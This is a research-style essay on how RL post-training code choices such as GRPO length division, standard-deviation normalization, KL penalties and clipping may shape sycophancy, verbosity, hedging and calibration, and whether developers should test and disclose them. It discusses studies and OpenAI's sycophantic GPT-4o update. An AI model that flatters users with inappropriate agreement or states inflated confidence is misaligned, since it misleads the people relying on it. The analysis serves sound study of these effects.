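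The studies' results on backing down may differ because a model can more easily abandon a verdict someone else wrote for it than an answer it chose. Yao, Parihar and colleagues also scored factual questions, where a model may have a stronger reason to keep its answer.

In Huang and Cai's study, post-training lowered average sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B's Instruct version and raised it in the Think version, by about 15 points or less. Across 29 training histories, the median change in how often models gave way to an opposing opinion was 11 points. These changes reflect everything that differs between the stages, including data, objectives and code, so the effect of code alone could be larger than the total change if the data had the opposite effect.

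An average can also stay the same while the model changes its verdict under pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions these would be for the released Tülu-3 8B, after accounting for those where it changed its verdict without pressure. Adding the behaviour of its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining prediction error, while adding that of a model post-trained differently from the same base removed only 19 percent. A test of a code change should therefore compare answers question by question as well as on average.

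### Rubrics and preference data

The reward is a well-supported rival explanation for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using a second model to grade its replies against a rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, one rubric emphasized the value and another its opposite. The researchers measured inappropriate agreement, which means going along with a claim that the reply should have corrected or qualified.

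After 1,000 steps, the rate averaged 39.88 percent with the emphasizing rubrics, 36.93 percent with their opposites and 37.89 percent with a neutral one. The gap between paired rubrics grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and was in the same direction in all 20 pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, that would happen about one time in a million.

The effect is modest even though the researchers selected values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Every run divided by the standard deviation, so the experiment shows the reward's effect under only one version of the code. Repeating it without that division would show whether the division amplifies a rubric's slight preference for agreement.

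Human preference data favor agreement less strongly than many accounts of sycophancy suggest. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. That change involved no training, so a developer investigating a flattering chatbot should also check what information the product puts in the prompt.

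Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how even a small preference in the reward can grow. When the KL penalty is strong, the share of replies that agree with a false belief changes by about

$$\Delta p\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share before training and the bracket is the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting the user. With $\beta=1$ and a difference of 0.2, a model that agrees half the time would do so about 5 points more often, while one that agrees 2 percent of the time would change by only 0.4 points. The same reward can therefore have very different effects on two starting models.

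Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. This follows for the ideal policy they analyze, which exactly maximizes the reward subject to the KL penalty. Their formula has no terms for length division, group spread or clipping, so it can't show whether real training code adds its own bias.

Verbosity could also come from the reward model, since many reward models give longer replies higher scores. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment without a length penalty, the average reply grew from 192 tokens to 204. Every run used the same GRPO code, so the experiment can't show whether the reward or the code made replies longer.

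### A one-change test on a conversational model

To test whether an implementation detail changes these traits, a developer could start from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which both of these teams trained with GRPO. The developer would train one set of models with standard GRPO, a second with a constant in place of the length divisor, and a third with one constant for all groups in place of each group's standard deviation. The prompts, reward model and other settings would stay the same.

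The third set should divide by a constant equal to the typical spread of the scores. If that spread were 3 points, deleting the division would make the reward's part of the update about three times as large relative to the KL penalty. Any change in style might then come from the relatively weaker penalty rather than from treating groups differently.

The developer would measure these traits together on prompts that training never used:

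| Trait | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per reply, separately for right and wrong answers |
| Hedging | Qualifications per reply and per 1,000 tokens |
| Calibration | Stated confidence, accuracy and the gap between them |
| Agreement | Response to a claim in the prompt and to pushback, when the user is right and when the user is wrong |

Hedging should be measured both per reply and per token, because shorter replies have less room for qualifications. If a change cuts replies from 200 tokens to 150 and qualifications from four to three, the model still hedges at the same rate per token. If qualifications fall to one, the model has become more assertive. Tests of whether a model changes its answer when a user disagrees should include cases where the user is right, since otherwise a model that never changes its answer would look ideal.

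The test would need more data than earlier ones. With four seeds per setting, Lamparth and colleagues' 95 percent intervals for abandoning correct answers were about plus or minus 6 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, about the size of the rubric effect, a developer would need roughly 16 times as many independent measurements, spread over more seeds and questions. Adding a set of models with a length penalty of 8 would show whether the test can detect a known effect on confidence and accuracy.

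Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was not trained to reason at length before it answers, so studying expressions of doubt in reasoning requires a second experiment. A version of OLMo-3 7B that already writes "wait" would be suitable, because reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word. Training that model on both conversation and mathematics, while changing one line of code at a time, would show whether the code affects how often the model expresses doubt in its reasoning and whether that doubt also appears in the answer the user reads.

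## Whether such choices should be disclosed and tested as alignment decisions

When a company changes what its reward favours, it is plainly making a decision about alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Changing a divisor in the training code looks more like routine engineering. The argument for giving both changes the same scrutiny has four premises:

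1. Implementation details change a model's traits.
2. Some of those traits affect users' safety or judgment.
3. Reward and accuracy figures don't reveal the change.
4. Testing or disclosure would catch it at an acceptable cost.

Someone who accepts all four still has to say what developers should do. They could record the choice internally, test its effect on traits, tell a regulator about it, or publish it. Recording a setting takes almost no effort, while publishing it may help a competitor, so an argument that justifies requiring developers to record a setting may not justify requiring them to publish it.

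Some researchers already support parts of this. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) wants every training run to include a file listing such settings. Shah and colleagues want KL settings with a correct gradient to be the default. Their aim is reproducible and stable training, though, and neither work bases its argument on harm to users.

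### Effects that depend on the recipe

Controlled comparisons show that implementation details can change the length and variety of a model's answers and the probabilities a forecasting model states. The first premise is therefore well supported for those traits, but it is a guess for hedging and flattery, because no known comparison shows that implementation details change them.

Even the demonstrated effects may not carry over to another company's model. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested common techniques within a single framework and found that the effects of most depended on the type of model, the data, the reward and the numerical settings. For example, averaging the loss over tokens helped models that were only pretrained but did little for models that had also learned to follow instructions. Commercial chatbots have learned to follow instructions, so experiments on pretrained models may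 exaggerate what a user would notice.

These results were for accuracy, though, and a change can alter a trait without affecting accuracy. The objection is also stronger against fixed rules than against testing. Banning division by response length would make little sense, because answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, and both methods divide by it. But if the effect depends on the recipe, a developer has to measure it rather than look it up. The literature doesn't settle the choice either. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that published methods variously recommend dividing advantages by the spread of each group's rewards, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

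A harder problem is deciding what to test, because settings that seem unrelated to learning can affect the update. To save memory, Verma tried generating training responses with a compressed copy of the model. For 18.6 percent of tokens, the ratio between the two models' probabilities fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, the usual clip limits. Verma concludes that the clip was silently acting on about one token in five. The true share is probably lower, since the clip acts only when a ratio has moved in the direction the update favours, but a choice made to save memory still changed which tokens the model learned from.

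No developer can run a full experiment on every such setting, but the Price equation suggests a way to choose which ones to test that needs little compute. The developer takes a saved batch of responses, computes the weight each version of the code gives each response, and checks whether the weights correlate with a trait. Suppose 40 percent of the responses contain a hedge. Under the old code, hedged and unhedged responses both have an average weight of zero. Under the new code, hedged responses average −0.06 and unhedged ones +0.04. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.10), or −0.024, so the new code pushes hedging down and is worth a full experiment.

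This check needs no training run, but it covers only one update and does not account for how a change on one prompt affects others through shared parameters. A small covariance does not guarantee safety if it has the same sign in every batch, because its effects accumulate over updates.

### Whether verbosity is a safety problem

Many effects of these choices are matters of product quality. A long-winded answer wastes time and money, but the user can see that it is long and ask for a shorter one. Treating every such annoyance as an alignment failure would make the serious cases harder to notice.

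Overconfidence is different because a user can't detect it in a single answer. Suppose a company's staff review any forecast that a model gives with less than 90 percent confidence. The model makes 1,000 forecasts of events that each have a 70 percent chance of happening. If it states 70 percent, the staff review all of them. If it states 99 percent, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can teach a model to do, its forecasts are just as accurate, but the staff review none and about 300 wrong ones go through.

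Flattery can also escape notice, since the person it misleads may enjoy it. After its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. At least one large developer therefore accepts that a model's personality can be a safety matter. However, OpenAI was describing how a finished model behaved, and it attributed that behaviour mainly to the reward.

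The second premise therefore holds for traits that users rely on but cannot check, such as a model's stated confidence and its agreement with them, but it is weak for length alone. Length is still worth testing, because a change that shortens answers might also remove their qualifications, just as a penalty on length can shift a bias to another trait.

### Why not just test the finished model

The forecasting experiments are the clearest support for the third premise, since overconfident and well-calibrated models had nearly the same accuracy. Even accuracy can depend on how a developer measures it. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model that appeared to gain 16.7 points on AIME when it always chose its most likely next token, but got worse when it reasoned at length before answering.

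According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, some expert testers correctly suspected a problem before launch, saying the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

The best objection to treating training code as a special concern is that developers only need better tests of the finished model. An overconfident model misleads people whether the cause was the reward, the data or a divisor in the training code. A company that measures calibration before release can hold the model back without knowing the cause, and customers don't need to know it either. The objection is largely right about the decision to release, and a developer with money for only one kind of test should test the finished model.

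Knowing what causes a trait tells a developer what to measure. An engineer who knows that the code divides by the spread of rewards, and that the reward scores the model's probability estimates, has a specific reason to check calibration. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and a company can overlook a less familiar trait even more easily.

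The right fix also depends on the cause. If overconfidence comes from the division, replacing one proper scoring rule with another may not remove it. Because training code is reused across models, a company that fixes one model's overconfidence with extra fine-tuning, without finding the cause, may have to fix it again in the next model.

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI combined many minor training adjustments that it had tested separately. Those tests could also measure personality traits with little extra work, because the runs already exist. The company would still need to measure the same traits in the combined model.

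### What testing would cost

Testing a change to one setting is cheap for a small model. Verma estimates that a 300-step GRPO run on mathematics with a four-billion-parameter model takes about 28 hours on one H100 graphics processor, which comes to about $84 at the assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

| Test | Runs | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, three seeds per version | 6 | 168 | $504 |
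| Five settings, each changed alone, with a shared baseline | 18 | 504 | $1,512 |
| Every combination of five settings | 96 | 2,688 | $8,064 |
| One setting, 64 seeds per version | 128 | 3,584 | $10,752 |

Detecting a small change in sycophancy would require roughly the 64 seeds in the last row, 16 times as many as the four Lamparth and colleagues used. Asking each model more questions would reduce the number of seeds needed only if most of the noise comes from the questions.

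Too few measurements can do more harm than none, because the developer may act on a false result. Verma first found that training at full numerical precision beat training on a compressed model by 6.7 points on AIME. With four seeds instead of one, the compressed model scored 2.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

None of this gives the cost for a leading company's largest model, which the company can't afford to train several times. It would have to test smaller models and assume that the results carry over, which is doubtful because the results are sensitive to model type. A reasonable compromise is to use small models to find which settings matter, then measure the same traits at several points during the large run. These measurements wouldn't prove what caused a change, but they would show whether the predicted change appeared.

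### Trade secrets and unreadable settings

Companies may object that their training recipes are trade secrets, and that is some reason not to publish exact settings. The formulas are mostly public. The aggregation rule, for example, is probably one of the eight loss types in Hugging Face's TRL library or something close to them. But a rival would still learn something valuable from knowing which one a leading company had chosen after months of expensive experiments. Companies have much less reason to avoid recording the settings internally or showing them to a regulator that must keep them confidential, and hardly any reason to withhold measurements of a finished model's traits.

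Outsiders might also not understand the settings, because the names vary between programs. According to Shah and colleagues' list, a developer who wants the K1 estimate in the reward sets the penalty type to "kl" in verl and the estimator to "k1" in OpenRLHF. The label "dapo" is also unreliable. The DAPO recipe has no KL penalty, but EasyDeL's *grpo config*, the settings page of another training library, combines the "dapo" loss type with a default KL weight of 0.04.

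A disclosure can avoid this confusion by giving formulas instead of names. A specialist could then spot problems that the company had missed. For instance, the formulas might show that the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then divides by each group's standard deviation. Each step looks harmless alone, but the combination can badly distort training.

Most users will never read such a sheet, and they don't need to. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model can use a statement that it was right on 70 percent of the questions where it claimed 90 percent confidence.

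### Library defaults

Some developers make these choices without knowing it. The first example in Hugging Face's TRL manual trains a small model on mathematics problems and specifies only the model, the reward and the data. Every other setting takes its default value, including a maximum response length of 256 tokens, which is short for a mathematics solution. Responses that are cut off at this limit still count toward the loss unless the developer changes another default.

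TRL's defaults have changed. In early 2025, TRL divided each response's loss by its length and gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.04, according to Hugging Face's manual for version 0.14.0. By version 0.22.1, it no longer divided by each response's length and had no KL penalty by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* attributed the first change to the length bias and the second to studies that had found the penalty unnecessary.

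The verl library, which the DAPO team used, has its own defaults, documented in its *Config Explanation* and its Chinese guide to training settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明*.

| Library | Loss aggregation | KL penalty | Division by group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.14.0 | Mean per response | Weight 0.04 | Yes |
| TRL, mid-2026 | Mean over all tokens | None | Yes |
| verl | Mean over all tokens | None in the loss; weight 0.001 if switched on | Yes, with GRPO |
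| EasyDeL | "dapo" | Weight 0.04 | Yes |

A developer who ran the same script before and after upgrading TRL would therefore have trained with two different objectives. Only the older one would have penalized drift from the reference model.

In verl, the line that turns off the KL loss has the comment "True for GRPO". Someone who selects GRPO but overlooks the comment trains without the penalty that GRPO's original formula includes. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page adapted from verl's documentation, lists three settings to change when switching to Dr. GRPO, which control the aggregation rule, the KL loss and the division by standard deviation. A developer who changes only one or two of them gets a mixture of the two algorithms that neither name describes.

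Verma reports that the same recipe gives different results in TRL, verl and Open-R1 because their aggregation defaults differ, and concludes that no one should publish "GRPO results" without naming the aggregation rule. Even naming the rule may not be enough. One TRL option averages over the tokens in the local batch, which is the portion that one processor handles at a time. If that batch contains a single response, the option averages over each response separately. A developer who shrinks the local batch to save memory can therefore bring back the length bias without changing the loss setting.

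Documentation can also be wrong about a default. TRL applies a correction when a separate program generates the responses, and the mid-2026 manual gives one method as the default in its list of settings but labels another "(default)" in the description below. The reliable record is the value the program used, which the code can save automatically at the start of a run.

A record of the training settings can't show whether the code has a bug. Verma describes a fault in verl that affected responses without an end-of-text token. The code treated the padding after them as real text, which distorted the loss, the KL penalty and the advantages. Training didn't crash, and an accurate list of the settings would have looked normal, so only a check of the code or of the model's behaviour could have caught the fault.

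### What developers publish

Open recipes often give enough detail for others to repeat a run. The DAPO team published its clip limits, length limit, aggregation rule and treatment of cut-off answers, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives settings for reproducing them. It lists one of DAPO's five components as unsupported. That component, dynamic sampling, replaces prompts whose responses all earn the same score. A run using TRL is therefore close to the published recipe but not identical.

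Research papers on training methods can be just as specific. Shah and colleagues report their batch size, length limit, learning rate, aggregation rule, KL settings and hardware. They mostly measured accuracy, training stability and entropy. This is typical of work on reasoning models, so a reader can often reproduce a model's training without learning how it affects hedging or agreement with users.

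Closed developers tend to publish many measurements of behaviour and very little about training code in their system cards, the reports that accompany major releases. In its GPT-5 card from August 2025, OpenAI explains that it used reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before answering. In its Claude 4 card from May 2025, Anthropic lists human feedback, training on written principles and the training of selected character traits. Neither card gives an aggregation rule, a KL estimator, clip limits or a truncation rule.

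Developers may disclose less about smaller updates. OpenAI did not announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to explain known limitations even for incremental updates, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its post-mortem gave more detail than the release notes. It named an added reward signal and described how the company combines and reviews changes, but gave no weights or formulas. Outsiders learned these details only after the update had failed in public.

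The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by academic researchers, suggests that companies have become less open overall. Companies averaged about 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The scores cover many subjects, including data, computing power and the effects of deployment, so a high score doesn't mean a company has disclosed how its reinforcement learning code works.

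### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to addressing these choices than any system card. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training methods and techniques, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimize for, and the relevance of the different parameters.

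A rule for combining losses could easily count as a key design choice. But the Act does not mention aggregation rules, KL estimators or clipping, so developers have to judge which choices are key. A developer who regards length division as routine code would have no reason to list it. The phrase "designed to optimise for" has a similar weakness. If the code also favours short right answers and long wrong ones, but nobody designed it to, a developer can still truthfully answer that the model is designed to optimise for "correct solutions".

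The Act requires more from providers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must also document how they evaluated the model, the results, and any adaptations they made, including alignment and fine-tuning. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the general documentation duty if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model has systemic risk.

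The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its documentation form has entries for the design of the training process and for how and why the company made its key choices. These entries are for the authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive different information, and the public receives a summary of the training data. European law therefore lets a regulator ask about implementation details, but it doesn't require companies to publish them or to test how each one affects a model's traits.

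A regulator can't learn from documentation how a training choice affects a model's traits if the developer never measured the effect. If a company lists "division by group standard deviation" without trait results, an official may have no idea whether to worry.

### Which duties the argument supports

Recording the settings helps engineers find bugs and repeat results, so it is worthwhile even for someone who rejects the first premise. Verma's run file includes the aggregation rule, whether standard-deviation normalization is used, the KL estimator with its placement and weight, the random seeds, and the software versions. Each entry guards against a failure that Verma describes. A developer would also need to record the clip limits, how cut-off responses are treated, and the local batch size to cover the effects discussed here.

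The case for testing is strong when a change alters the relative weight of responses in training and people will rely on a trait it might affect. For example, a company whose model states probabilities should test whether a change in normalization affects calibration. For hedging and flattery, the evidence supports a few exploratory experiments to find out whether routine testing is worth the money.

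Verma proposes checks that every model should pass before a team adopts it, with thresholds set in advance. The checks cover accuracy on at least 500 questions, entropy, variation in the rewards, distance from the reference model and formatting errors. Accuracy has to improve by more than chance would explain. None of the checks measures calibration, hedging or agreement with the user, but a team could add tests for these to the same procedure.

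Reporting these training choices to a regulator makes sense for widely used models, where a hidden fault could mislead many people. The reports should include trait measurements, because settings alone are hard to judge. Requiring every small laboratory to report its clip limits would create a lot of paperwork about models that almost nobody uses.

The argument for publication is weakest for a commercial developer's exact settings. It is stronger for trait measurements, which help users and reveal little about the recipe. Developers who already release their weights and recipes have less to lose from publishing both settings and measurements, and other teams are likely to copy their code along with any bias in it.

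### A one-page disclosure

This example and its numbers are invented. The developer of a chat model with four billion parameters has just stopped dividing the loss by each response's length.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Loss aggregation | Sum of token losses, divided by 4,096 times the number of responses. Previously, the mean per response. |
| Normalization | Reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch |
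| KL penalty | K2, placed in the loss, weight 0.01. The reference is the model before reinforcement learning. |
| Clip limits | 0.2 down, 0.28 up. Two updates per batch; the clip removed 0.4 percent of tokens. |
| Truncation | Limit of 4,096 tokens. Cut-off responses score 0 and stay in the loss. They fell from 6 percent of responses to 1 percent. |
| Sampling | The program that writes responses uses the same numerical precision as the training program. |
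| Runs | Four seeds per version. The training program saved the settings and software versions when each run began. |

The second table gives averages over 1,000 prompts not used in training. The last column shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the four seeds, for whichever of the two trained versions has the larger gap.

| Trait | Before reinforcement learning | Old aggregation | New aggregation | Gap between seeds |
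|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per right answer | 180 | 190 | 185 | 12 |
| Tokens per wrong answer | 240 | 330 | 255 | 25 |
| Qualifications per 1,000 tokens | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Right answers dropped after pushback | 40% | 44% | 43% | 6 points |
| Wrong answers corrected after pushback | 55% | 57% | 56% | 6 points |

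If the developer had reported only accuracy, the new rule would seem to have changed nothing. Reporting length as well would make the rule look like a clear improvement, since wrong answers became 75 tokens shorter. But qualifications also fell, from about 1.9 per answer to 1.3 (third row), which is a reason for caution. The drop per 1,000 tokens is three times the gap between seeds, so shorter answers don't fully explain it.

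The gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose only from 0.22 to 0.24, which variation between seeds could explain. The small differences in how the model responded to pushback could also be due to chance. The developer might keep the new rule and check whether the missing qualifications were empty phrases or warnings that users needed.

The developer could give both tables to a regulator and publish only the second, with its two middle columns relabelled "previous version" and "current version". A rival would then learn that some change had shortened wrong answers, but not which change.
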